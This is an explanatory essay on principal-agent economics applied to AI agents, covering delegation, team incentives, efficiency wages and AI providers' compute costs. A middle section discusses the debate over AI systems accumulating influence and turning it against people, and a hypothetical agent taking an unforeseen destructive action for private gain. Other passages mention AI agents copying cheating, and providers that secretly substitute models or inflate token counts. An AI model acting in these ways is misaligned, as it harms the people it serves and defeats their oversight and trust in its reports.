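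Jensen and Meckling stressed that the manager ends up paying for the perquisite. Buyers of the shares foresee it and offer 50 less for their half of the firm. The manager gains 60 from the perquisite but loses 50 on the shares they kept and receives 50 less for those they sold, a net loss of 40. They would gladly promise to forgo the perquisite if buyers could enforce the promise. This result does not depend on the manager's willingness to work.

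Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, use a private benefit to explain why some firms cannot borrow. An entrepreneur needs outside money for a project. They can run it well, or choose a version that is less likely to succeed but gives them a private benefit *B*. Everyone is risk-neutral, and nobody can end up with negative wealth.

Suppose success is worth 200, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and *B* is 20 in money. If the entrepreneur keeps *R* after success, they run the project well when 0.8*R* ≥ 0.4*R* + 20, so *R* must be at least 50. The entrepreneur then gets at least 40 on average, which leaves at most 160 − 40 = 120 for investors. If the project costs 130, investors who only need to break even will not fund all of it, even though it earns 30 more than it costs on average. The project can go ahead only if the entrepreneur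 puts in at least 10 of their own money.

A bank can help by monitoring. Suppose that by spending 10 it can rule out the worst abuses and reduce the private benefit to 12. The entrepreneur then needs a stake of only 30 after success. But nobody can verify that the bank has monitored, so it too needs a stake, of at least 10/0.4 = 25 after success. The expected values of the two stakes are 24 and 20, which leaves 116 for other investors. If banks compete, the bank puts up 10 itself, since it expects to receive 20 and spends 10 on monitoring. The entrepreneur now needs to put up only 4.

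The private benefit leaves a larger rent than an effort cost of the same size. An agent with an effort cost of 20 and no money would also need to receive 50 after success, or 40 on average, but 20 of that average would only offset the effort cost. The entrepreneur has no effort cost, so the whole 40 is rent.

In this model, running the project badly counts as shirking, even though no one works less. Caballero uses the word the same way in *The Credit Crunch*, lecture slides for an MIT course. Holmstrom and Tirole add that *B* can also stand for an opportunity cost, whatever the entrepreneur gives up by being diligent. An AI agent would have this kind of private stake if it had some other use for its time.

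### An informed agent who wants a bigger number

The principal can control a pet project by paying for results. Many papers leave out both pay and effort and examine what the principal can do when the agent knows more and wants something slightly different.

Suppose a firm has to choose the size *y* of a new plant. The owner's ideal size is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the manager knows θ, and the manager's ideal size is θ + *b*. The owner's loss is (*y* − θ)² and the manager's is (*y* − θ − *b*)². No size takes more work than another.

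Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, offer several economic reasons, besides the enjoyment of power, why a manager might want the plant to be too big. For example, a large staff may impress future employers and make the manager's post harder to abolish.

Let *b* be 0.1. If the owner decides without any information, the best choice is 0.5. The average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

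The owner could ask the manager what θ is. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending a message costs nothing and commits nobody to anything. Fully honest reporting can't last, because if the owner believed every report, the manager would add 0.1 to the true value, and the owner would learn to subtract it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the manager in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in.

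The owner responds to a message by choosing the midpoint of the interval it indicates. A manager whose θ lies on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, so the manager's ideal, θ + *b*, has to lie halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. If there are two intervals, their lengths must be 0.3 and 0.7 to add up to 1. Three intervals are impossible, because even if the lowest had no length, the others would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1.

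The manager says "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the owner chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When θ is 0.3, the manager wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. An interval of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the average loss, so the average loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12 = 0.031.

More talk reduces the loss very little. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) show in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that even a neutral mediator who passes on messages and makes suggestions cannot get the loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.030 here. Two rounds of conversation reach that figure when *b* is at most 1/8, using Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's method.

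With *b* = 0.1, the manager first says whether θ is below 0.2. If it is, the owner chooses 0.1. If not, the two parties hold a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 4/9, the conversation stops and the owner chooses 0.6. Otherwise, the manager also says whether θ is below 0.4, and the owner chooses 0.3 if it is and 0.7 if it is not. The risk of ending up with 0.6 is just enough to deter a manager whose θ is slightly below 0.2 from claiming that it is higher. The average loss is exactly 0.030.

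The owner does much better by letting the manager decide. The manager chooses θ + 0.1, so the owner's loss is 0.1² = 0.010 whatever θ is. The owner gives up any say in the decision, but the decision uses all of the manager's information.

Holmström (1977, 1984) pioneered the study of how much freedom to give such an agent. The owner here should set a ceiling, *c*, on the plant's size. The ceiling binds whenever θ is above *c* − 0.1, and the plant then has size *c*. The best *c* is therefore the average of θ over those cases, (*c* − 0.1 + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 0.9. The manager chooses θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.8, and 0.9 otherwise. Below 0.8 the squared error is always 0.01, which contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the expected loss. Above 0.8 the error runs from 0.1 too high to 0.1 too low and contributes another 0.0007. Arve and Honryo's *Delegation and Communication* (2015) gives the general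 formula for the loss, *b*²(1 − 4*b*/3), which is 0.0087 here.

| How the owner proceeds | Average loss at *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Decides uninformed | 0.0833 |
| Decides after one round of talk | 0.0308 |
| Decides after two rounds of talk | 0.0300 |
| Lets the manager decide | 0.0100 |
| Lets the manager decide up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |

If the owner could observe θ, the loss would be zero, so each figure is the agency cost of that arrangement. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no rule based on the manager's report alone does better than the ceiling, even one that chooses the size at random. To bring the decisions for low θ closer to θ, the owner must stop the manager from exaggerating. Without payments, the only deterrent is to make the size uncertain when the manager asks for a larger plant, and this uncertainty adds more to the owner's loss than the lower decisions remove.

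Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegation to communication unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the plant example, the loss from one round of talk with *N* intervals is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. For two or more intervals, this is always greater than *b*², the loss from full delegation. Delegation is therefore better whenever informative talk is possible, which requires *b* to be below 0.25. It remains better than deciding uninformed until *b* reaches about 0.29.

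For some degrees of conflict, an intermediary can make listening better than delegating. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports more informative. The bound on mediation implies that in the plant example, listening through an intermediary can beat delegating only when *b* is above 0.25. Delegation with a ceiling is still better than listening through any intermediary.

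The owner must also stick to the ceiling. If θ turns out to be 0.95, both parties want a plant larger than 0.9, and a manager who can prove the value of θ will ask to reopen the decision. Arve and Honryo show that if the two can always decide jointly after the manager produces such proof, delegation breaks down and the manager reveals everything. If both have equal weight in the joint decision, they choose θ + 0.05 and the owner's loss is only 0.0025. The owner does worse than with the ceiling only if the manager has more than about 93% of the weight.

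All these losses come from *b*, and a flat wage does nothing to reduce them because the manager's pay is already flat. Charging the manager for the plant's size would help. Suppose the charge is 2*b*, or 0.2, per unit of size, with both losses measured in money. The manager would then minimize (*y* − θ − 0.1)² + 0.2*y* by choosing *y* = θ for every θ. The owner could return the average charge as a fixed sum and would get the right plant without learning θ in advance. Delegation models rule this out because, as Arve and Honryo explain, a manager's pay may depend on the firm's overall profit but hardly ever on each of the smaller decisions behind it.

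### Careers and gambles

An agent paid a flat wage can still have a stake in results, because other employers see them. In Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, managers and their superiors disagree about risk because of "career concerns rather than effort aversion". Investments reveal a manager's talent, and the manager's future wage depends on it.

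Suppose a manager is equally likely to be talented or not, and nobody knows which, including the manager. Next year a talented manager will be worth 100 to any employer and an untalented one nothing. The firm has an investment that costs 40 and returns 100 if the manager is talented and zero otherwise. Its average profit is 10, so the owner wants to invest. Investing would reveal whether the manager is talented, making next year's wage either 100 or 0. Without the investment, nobody finds out and the wage is 50. The average wage is the same either way, but a manager with square-root utility has an expected utility of 5 from investing and 7.07 from not investing, and so turns the investment down.

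The firm can insure the manager by promising that next year's wage will not fall below 50, and charge for this by paying less today. It can't prevent the wage from rising, because a manager who has proved talented could leave for 100. The contract is therefore an option on the manager's market value, which Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa find to be the optimal form. This creates the opposite problem, because the manager now expects a utility of 8.54 from investing and 7.07 from not investing, and would go ahead even if the investment cost 60 and lost 10 on average. The firm then has to ration capital, which may help explain why so many companies approve investment budgets centrally.

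The conflict in this model comes from the manager's risk aversion combined with learning about talent. Holmstrom and Tirole observe in *The Theory of the Firm* that it would arise even if the manager were naturally hardworking, and they suspect that career concerns cause more of the real problems with managers than effort does.

Concern for reputation can also reduce a conflict of interest. The same survey describes Mark Wolfson's study of oil-drilling partnerships, in which tax rules led the limited partners to pay for exploration and the general partner to pay for completing a well. Both shared the revenue. If completing a well costs 60 and brings in 100, a general partner who gets half the revenue would lose 10 by completing it and so would rather abandon it, even though the partnership as a whole would gain 40. Wolfson found that general partners completed more wells than this short-term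 reasoning implies, presumably because they wanted investors for their next venture. Share prices still reflected some conflict.

Another conflict arises when the agent can gamble at no cost. Daniel Barron, George Georgiadis and Jeroen Swinkels analysed this in 2020, in a model where the agent works and can then add risk to output without changing average output. A risk-neutral agent will add risk wherever each extra unit of output raises its pay by more than the last.

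For example, suppose output is 100 if the agent makes an effort that costs it 5, and 50 if it doesn't. A bonus of 5 for reaching 100 covers the cost of effort and leaves the agent with zero. If the agent instead makes no effort and stakes its 50 on a fair bet, it reaches 100 half the time and collects 2.5 on average. The bonus has to be 10 for working to be as good for the agent as betting. The principal does equally well by paying 10% of output, which gives the agent 10 if it works and an average of 5 if it doesn't, whether or not it bets. In the general model, a linear contract is optimal when the agent is risk-neutral and its pay has a floor.

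Gambling takes no effort, yet this conflict disappears when the effort cost does. If the agent would produce 100 anyway, the principal can pay a flat wage, and the agent gains nothing from a bet. Paying for results creates the temptation to gamble, and in this example the principal pays for results only because work is costly to the agent. Conflicts that come from a pet project, a preference for a larger plant or a career to protect, however, exist before anyone writes a contract.

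### Does agency theory limit the harm from misaligned AI?

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, some of them come to seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano was in effect predicting enormous agency problems, which nothing in the large literature on agency supports.

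Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly as fast as the value of what agents do, so that people still gain on balance as AI improves. Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, such as noisier results, more hidden information, and agents who are more averse to risk or better able to coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they usually find modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be better off with stupider ones.

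Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson in 2020 after consulting Christiano and several economists. Christiano told them that the scenario does not require unusually large rents, because AI agents could accumulate ordinary ones and later use the resulting influence against people. A model of a single contract does not cover this possibility. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found two.

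Neither side emphasized the cost of effort, though the rents they discuss are often derived from it. In the original project, where pay has no floor, the agent earns no rent. A reader raised this kind of case with Carlier and Davidson, who then changed their wording to say that AI agents could, rather than would, earn rents. With a floor on pay, an effort cost produces a rent, which disappears when effort is free. With a floor and a private benefit, the agent earns a rent even when effort is free, as with the entrepreneur's rent of 40. An AI system that has no cost of effort could therefore earn rents if it had some other stake in its actions and its principal could not fine it.

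The entrepreneur's rent behaves partly as Hanson expects. If the project and the private benefit both grow tenfold, the rent does too, and its share of the total stays the same. But the rent doubles to 80 if good and bad conduct become harder to tell apart, so that diligence raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 instead of from 0.4 to 0.8. Carlier and Davidson likewise expect rents to rise if more capable agents are harder to monitor.

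They also suggest that competition could keep rents low, since AI systems are easy to copy. In the lending model, competition lowers rents only if applicants pay money in advance. An applicant who offered to accept less than 50 after success would no longer have a reason to be diligent, so the investors would turn the offer down. An applicant with savings could give up part of the rent by putting 10 into the project. An AI agent with no assets can't do this, however many copies compete for the job.

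Rents measure what the agent gains, and the principal can lose far more than that. Suppose the agent with the pet project, whose contract pays 121 after success and 36 after failure, also has a third action that the principal has not thought of. This action makes the project fail, gives the agent a private benefit of 5 and destroys something else worth 10,000 to the principal. The agent gets a utility of 6 + 5 = 11 from this action and 10 from honest work, so it takes the third action to gain one unit of utility, and the principal loses more than 10,000.

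If the principal had known about this action, it could have been prevented cheaply by widening the gap *s* − *f* from 5 to 6.25, which raises average pay from 104 to 106.25. The modest losses in standard models thus depend on a principal who knows everything the agent might do and can decline to hire it if the terms are bad. This is Carlier and Davidson's main reason for doubting that the literature is very informative about AI accidents, because the people who fear such accidents expect AI systems to find actions that nobody foresaw. A more intelligent agent may have more actions to choose from, which the assumption of perfect rationality does not capture.

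Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists would have had every reason to fix models that ignore this if those models missed a large share of actual agency problems. The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought little can be learned from models with unaware principals, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. That is true of the third action, where the size of the loss is the 10,000 assumed at the start. The record of ordinary agency relationships that Hanson relies on is still evidence that people seldom overlook actions that destructive when they hire other people. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on whether AI agents have a wider range of harmful actions than human agents, and on how many of those actions their principals can foresee.

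## Teams and monitoring when some members never shirk

Nearly all the agents discussed so far work alone. In a team, the principal may see only the group's total output and so be unable to tell who shirked. An AI member that always works also changes what the human members gain by shirking, sometimes making it more attractive.

### Free riding

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmstrom studied groups whose members choose their effort privately. If the members divide the group's output among themselves, they work too little, or "free ride", because each bears the full cost of their own effort but gets only part of what it produces.

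Suppose ten members share output equally, and each unit of effort adds 1 to output. An effort of *e* costs a member *ke*²/2, and effort cannot exceed 1. Extra effort earns the member 1/10 per unit and costs *ke* per unit, so each member chooses the smaller of 1 and 1/(10*k*). A unit of effort is worth 1 to the group, so the efficient effort is the smaller of 1 and 1/*k*. The table compares the group's gain, output minus effort costs, at the chosen and efficient levels.

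| *k* | Efficient effort | Chosen effort | Gain if efficient | Actual gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.50 | 1.90 | 5.60 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.00 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

As the cost of effort, *k*, falls, the loss from free riding grows at first, because the effort that members withhold would have been worth more to the group. In a team of ten, free riding ends when *k* falls to 0.1. With *n* members, it ends at *k* = 1/*n*, so a larger group needs a lower cost. At *k* = 0, members strictly prefer to work because each receives a share of the output they add, whereas under a flat wage they would be indifferent.

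Without the limit on effort, members would always do a tenth of the efficient amount, and the loss would be 4.05/*k*, which grows without bound as *k* falls.

Holmstrom proved that if efficient effort is below the limit, no rule that always divides the whole output among the members achieves the first-best. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) fills in the details of the proof. Suppose one member slacks slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces, so the member saves about ε. Only a pay cut of at least ε would deter this. Since nobody knows who slacked, all ten members must take the cut, so total pay must fall by at least 10ε even though there is only ε less to divide.

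At a member's maximum effort, the last bit of effort can cost less than it produces. In the example, slacking that lowers output by ε saves the member only *k*ε, so losing at least *k*ε in pay is enough to deter it. When the ten members divide the output among themselves, their pay cuts add up to ε, so all ten can be deterred only if 10*k*ε is no more than ε, which requires *k* to be 0.1 or less. Equal shares cut each member's pay by 0.1ε, so they achieve the first-best whenever any division of the output can.

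Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in a principal who keeps whatever the members do not receive. At *k* = 1, the principal could pay each member 0.6 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacked would save at most 0.5 in effort costs and lose 0.6 in pay, so each member works if they expect the others to. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships.

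The members could hardly run this scheme by themselves. Rasmusen (2005) doubts in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that they would throw away an output of 99 because the target was 100. Free riding can also return if luck affects output. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the remedy does not work in general when members are risk-averse.

AI members can reduce free riding in such a partnership, depending on how the partners pay for them. Suppose five of the ten members are replaced by AI agents that always exert an effort of 1 and are paid for with a fixed fee. Each of the five remaining people now gets a fifth of any extra output and chooses an effort equal to the smaller of 1 and 1/(5*k*). At *k* = 0.2, each person's effort doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the AI provider charged half of the output instead, each person would again get a tenth of any extra output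 and exert an effort of only 0.5.

### The threat of dismissal

Many employers pay a fixed wage, without shares or bonuses, and fire people they catch shirking. This deters shirking only if losing the job leaves the worker worse off. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how high the wage must be for the threat of firing to work.

In the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, a worker either shirks or makes a fixed effort that costs *e* per year. Firms catch and dismiss shirkers at a rate of *q* per year. Jobs also end for other reasons at a rate *b*, unemployed people find jobs at a rate *a*, and workers discount the future at a rate *r*. Shirking saves *e* a year but adds the risk of dismissal, so workers make the effort only if having a job is worth at least *e*/*q* more to them than being unemployed.

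Acemoglu (2024), in the lecture slides *Efficiency Wages*, gives a short derivation of the rest. A job with wage *w* is worth (*w* − *e* − *z*)/(*a* + *b* + *r*) more than unemployment, where *z* is the unemployment benefit. When as many people find jobs as lose them, *a* + *b* equals *b*/*u*, where *u* is the unemployment rate. The lowest wage that prevents shirking is then

*w* = *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*b*/*u* + *r*).

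The first two terms replace the benefit and compensate the worker for effort. The last is a premium that makes the job worth keeping, and at a given unemployment rate it is proportional to the effort cost. Suppose jobs last five years on average (*b* = 0.2), catching a shirker takes three months on average (*q* = 4), *r* is 0.05 and unemployment is 5%. The premium is then about 1.01*e*, and it would be zero if effort had no cost.

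With full employment, no wage would be high enough to prevent shirking, because a worker who lost one job would find another at once. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that when firms cannot monitor perfectly, some unemployment is necessary to keep workers from shirking. Workers with no cost of effort would not need the threat of unemployment to make them work.

The unemployment rate also depends on the effort cost, *e*. Suppose there is no unemployment benefit and each worker adds 100 a year to output however many the firms hire. Firms then hire until the wage that prevents shirking reaches 100. Unemployment is 5.1% if *e* is 50 and 0.26% if *e* is 5. Because the wage is 100 in both cases, lowering *e* from 50 to 5 raises the premium, the wage minus *e*, from 50 to 95. But unemployment becomes so brief that a worker who loses a job loses only *e*/*q*, which falls from 12.5 to 1.25.

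The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Acemoglu describes Cappelli and Chauvin's 1991 study of a carmaker that paid the same wage at all its plants. Where that wage was higher relative to other local wages, the firm dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. The model predicts this, though better-paid jobs may also attract more conscientious people.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They write that most people dislike work, but that developers can ostensibly design an AI agent's reward function to prevent shirking, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. That would remove one limit on the size of firms. The wage formula gives the same result for effort, since the premium is zero when *e* is zero. But an agent with a pet project may still need monitoring, and Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure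 what an AI agent is optimizing.

If AI agents took enough jobs to raise unemployment from 5% to 10%, the premium paid to people who do mind working would fall from about 1.01*e* to 0.51*e*, because dismissal would hurt them more. Within a team, however, replacing people with AI can raise the pay of those who remain.

### Workers who watch each other

In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) study a team whose members work one after another. Each sees whether the person just before them worked. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each worker a bonus if it does and nothing otherwise. An AI agent can replace one worker. Its effort costs as much as a person's, but the principal pays for it directly and the AI always works.

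Suppose there are three workers, effort costs 1, and the probability of success is 0.1 if nobody works, 0.2 if one does, 0.4 if two do and 0.8 if all three do. The efforts are complementary because each worker's effort raises the probability of success more when the others work too.

In the cheapest arrangement, it is in each worker's interest to work if their predecessor did and to shirk otherwise. The last worker's bonus is 2.5. If both of the others have worked, the last worker's effort raises the probability of success by 0.4, which is worth 1 and just covers the cost of effort. If the middle worker has shirked, the same effort adds only 0.2, which is worth 0.5, so the last worker shirks too.

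When one worker shirks, those later in the line therefore shirk too. If the first worker shirks, the probability of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The first worker's bonus *w* must satisfy 0.8*w* − 1 ≥ 0.1*w*, so the smallest bonus that works is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The principal pays it with probability 0.8, so the expected payment is 1.14. If the middle worker shirks, the last one does too and the probability falls to 0.2, so the middle worker's expected bonus is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. If only the last worker shirks, the probability falls to 0.4, so the last worker's expected bonus is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The expected cost of the whole team is 4.48.

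If the workers could not see each other, each would cost as much as the last worker, for a total of 6. The model builds on *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010), which showed that when efforts are complementary, incentives cost less when workers see more of what their peers do.

An AI in the line stops shirking from spreading. If the AI is in the middle and the first worker shirks, the AI still works, and the last worker sees this and works too. The probability of success then falls only to 0.4, so the first worker needs an average payment of 2 to work, instead of 1.14. The table shows the average cost of each place in the line, rounded to two decimals.

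| Team | First | Middle | Last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.48 |
| AI first | 1.00 (AI) | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.33 |
| AI in the middle | 2.00 | 1.00 (AI) | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| AI last | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 (AI) | 4.33 |

The AI is cheaper than any of the people it could replace, yet using it to replace the middle worker raises the total cost by 0.52. Replacing the last worker, who is the most expensive, saves 1.00 on that position but adds 0.86 to the cost of the other two. A manager who looked only at the pay of the person replaced would expect a saving about seven times as large as the real one.

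If the principal could observe effort, any of these teams would cost 3, enough to cover three people's effort or the AI's equivalent. The agency cost is therefore 1.48 for the all-human team and 1.33 for the best team with one AI in a fixed place. With two AI agents, the remaining person would cost 2 in any place, so the agency cost of one worker with a cost of effort is 1, about two thirds of that for three who watch each other. The agency cost is zero only when the team has no humans.

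### Replacing workers at random

The principal can do slightly better by keeping the workers guessing. Suppose the AI takes the first place with probability ρ and the last place otherwise, and the workers know ρ but not the outcome. A first worker who is still on the team can infer that the AI is last, and so costs 1.33. A last worker who is still there costs 2 as before. The middle worker, who doesn't know where the AI is, expects that shirking would leave a probability of success of 0.4 − 0.2ρ. The total cost is

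1 + 1.33(1 − ρ) + 2ρ + 0.8/(0.4 + 0.2ρ).

The total cost is lowest, at 4.27, when ρ is about 0.45. The whole saving of 0.07 comes from the middle worker, who costs 1.63 when unsure where the AI is. If that worker knew, the cost would be 1.33 or 2 depending on the AI's place, which averages 1.70 with these probabilities. Uncertainty lowers the cost because the necessary bonus rises at an increasing rate as shirking does less damage.

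Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their model, it is always best to choose at least partly at random which worker the AI replaces. In a team of three, the best plan never replaces the middle worker and replaces the last at least as often as the first. A firm could do this by assigning the AI to different places on different projects or shifts.

They also find that the principal may leave the AI idle part of the time. This happens when the square of the probability of success with one worker exceeds the product of the probabilities with none and with three. The example does not meet this condition, since 0.2² = 0.04 is less than 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It would if the probability of success with no workers were 0.01 instead of 0.1. An AI that always works would then protect the team from near-certain failure, so the first worker would have less to fear from shirking. The best policy in that case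 is to put the AI in the last place about 56% of the time and otherwise use three people. This costs 4.25, slightly less than the 4.27 it costs if the AI always works somewhere.

Under the best policy, the workers' bonuses rise or stay the same. In the original example, the first worker's bonus rises from 1.43 to 1.67 and the middle worker's from 1.67 to 2.04, while the last worker's stays at 2.50. The average bonus rises, and the gap between the highest and lowest narrows. Bonuses rise because the AI makes the workers' shirking less damaging and therefore more tempting, not because the workers have become more productive.

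Some workers can be worse off despite higher bonuses, because the AI takes some of the work. The last worker's average rent falls from 1.00 to 0.45, while the middle worker's rises from 0.33 to 0.63 and the first worker's from 0.14 to 0.18. With other probabilities, the first worker's rent can also fall.

Giving the AI part of a worker's job does not help. Suppose it does half of the last worker's task. That worker's cost of effort halves, but so does the damage from shirking, so the necessary bonus is unchanged. The principal still pays that worker 2 on average, plus 0.5 for the AI. The other two workers need larger bonuses because the AI's half may stop shirking from spreading, and the total rises to 5.33.

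### When workers know which colleague is an AI

The benefits of randomness depend on workers being unable to tell an AI from a person. If everyone learns where the AI is before the principal sets the bonuses, the principal pays 4.33 whether the AI is first or last, so choosing between them at random saves nothing. The principal also no longer has a reason to leave the AI idle. Even when the project almost never succeeds without effort, the best team with an AI costs 4.33, while the all-human team costs 4.35.

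The case for leaving the middle worker in place still holds, because the costs of 4.33 and 5.00 already assume that everyone knows where the AI is. The claim that bonuses rise is true only in part. When everyone knows the AI's position, both remaining workers need larger bonuses if it is last, but nobody's bonus changes if it is first.

Cheng and colleagues argue that workers often cannot tell whether a teammate is an AI. They cite an experiment by Yan and others in which people working in groups correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time. These rates are so close that the participants could barely distinguish the two. Colleagues who work together for months may learn more. A firm that told its staff where it uses AI would lose the 0.07.

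### An AI that can stop working

The AI weakens the others' incentives because it works no matter what they do. In a variant of the model, the principal can program it to work only if its predecessor did. The principal then does best by always placing the AI last. Shirking now spreads as it did in the all-human team, so the first worker costs 1.14 and the middle worker 1.33. The AI costs 1, which brings the total to 3.48, much less than the 4.27 for the best use of an AI that always works. This result does not require secrecy, but the workers must know how the AI will respond.

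Cheng and colleagues describe this as a preference for an AI that "shirks occasionally" and is therefore less efficient. But in the model's equilibrium the AI never stops working, because the people before it never give it a reason to. If it did stop, it would be doing what the principal programmed it to do, so it would not be shirking in the usual sense. The principal values the threat that the AI will stop, much as the owner in Holmstrom's scheme benefits from a threat to withhold everyone's pay.

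The threat has to be credible. Once the middle worker had shirked, the project would have a 0.2 probability of success if the AI stopped and 0.4 if it carried on. The principal would then want to override the program, and workers who expected this would have less to fear from shirking. AI agents that copy a colleague's bad conduct, as some have copied cheating in experiments, might carry out the threat without being programmed to, but the principal could not count on them to respond only to shirking.

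Cheng and colleagues know of no existing AI system with this kind of monitoring and response built in, and they expect it to be expensive. An AI that could tell whether its predecessor had worked might be more useful if it reported this to the principal. The principal could then base the predecessor's pay on the report, and the predecessor's action would no longer be hidden.

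## The compute bill: an effort cost borne by the AI provider

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the AI on a team always exerts effort, and the principal pays for it. In practice that effort is computation, and the company that runs the AI usually pays for it first.

Most users send their requests to an AI provider and see only the answer. The provider pays for the chips and electricity, so it can save money by using a smaller model or by cutting short the model's reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. Even if the model has no cost of effort, the provider does, and its action is hidden from users.

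Economists often treat the model and the provider as a single agent. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) counts computation as an AI agent's effort and assumes that the agent bears the cost. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume in *Teaming Up with AI* that AI agents maximize pay minus costs, and concede that this partly conflates the agents with their providers.

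Their evidence is about a provider, Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code became worse at complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to a middle level. The changes saved computation but also made answers faster, so profit may not have been the motive. Either way, Anthropic chose to make them, and the example doesn't show that the model minded working.

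### Cheaper models and longer answers

Many providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. This creates two temptations, which a small example can show.

Suppose a correct result on a task is worth $10 to the user. The provider's large model succeeds with probability 0.9 and uses $1.00 of computation. Its small model succeeds with probability 0.6 and uses $0.10. The user has asked for the large model and pays $15 per million tokens. Either model writes 100,000 tokens.

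| Payment | What the provider does | Average pay | Provider's profit | User's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Uses the large model | $1.50 | $0.50 | $7.50 | $8.00 |
| Per token | Uses the small model | $1.50 | $1.40 | $4.50 | $5.90 |
| Per token | Uses the small model and doubles the length | $3.00 | $2.80 | $3.00 | $5.80 |
| $3 if correct | Uses the large model | $2.70 | $1.70 | $6.30 | $8.00 |

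In the second row, the provider shirks by choosing the model that costs it least, because payment per token works like a flat wage when the answer's length is fixed. In the third row, it also pads the answer, which a flat wage would not reward. Each extra token earns the same price whichever model writes it, so padding is most profitable with the small model.

Payment by results removes both temptations. If the user pays *b* for a correct result and nothing otherwise, the provider uses the large model when

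0.9*b* − 1.00 ≥ 0.6*b* − 0.10,

so *b* must be at least $3. Padding now costs the provider money and earns nothing.

Because the provider cannot be fined, it earns a rent, and the user pays more on average than the honest token price. A contract that paid $1.80 for a correct result and charged the provider $1.20 for a wrong one would give the same incentive at an average of $1.50. A large company could afford such penalties. Its risk would also be small because it is spread over many small tasks, so the premium that a risk-averse worker demands would matter little.

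Outsiders have found signs of both kinds of cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could replace a 405-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, and explains why users who see only the text have trouble noticing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports widespread substitution among the "shadow" services it audited, which sell unofficial access to well-known models. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), substitution is hardest to detect when a provider does it on only a small share of requests. In the example, using the small model for one task in twenty would raise the provider's profit by 4.5 cents per task, or 9%.

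Detection also has to allow for innocent changes. An audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of cases where the underlying model was different and 8% of cases where only a randomness setting had changed slightly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of padding in 7 of 15 third-party services, but stresses that this does not prove intent.

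A provider can charge for tokens that the model never wrote. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four, and the user sees the same word. They prove that when the total price is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, it removes the incentive to overreport only if it depends on the characters in the text. Charging by the character still rewards a longer answer, however. They also note that the provider usually sets the terms here, whereas in the textbook model the principal designs the contract.

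### When more reasoning is worth less than it costs

Competition does not necessarily stop a provider from using too much computation. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and a user who values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider's model is right 70% of the time with little reasoning, which costs the provider $0.25, and 90% of the time with a lot, which costs $1.00. Both providers charge 25% more than their costs.

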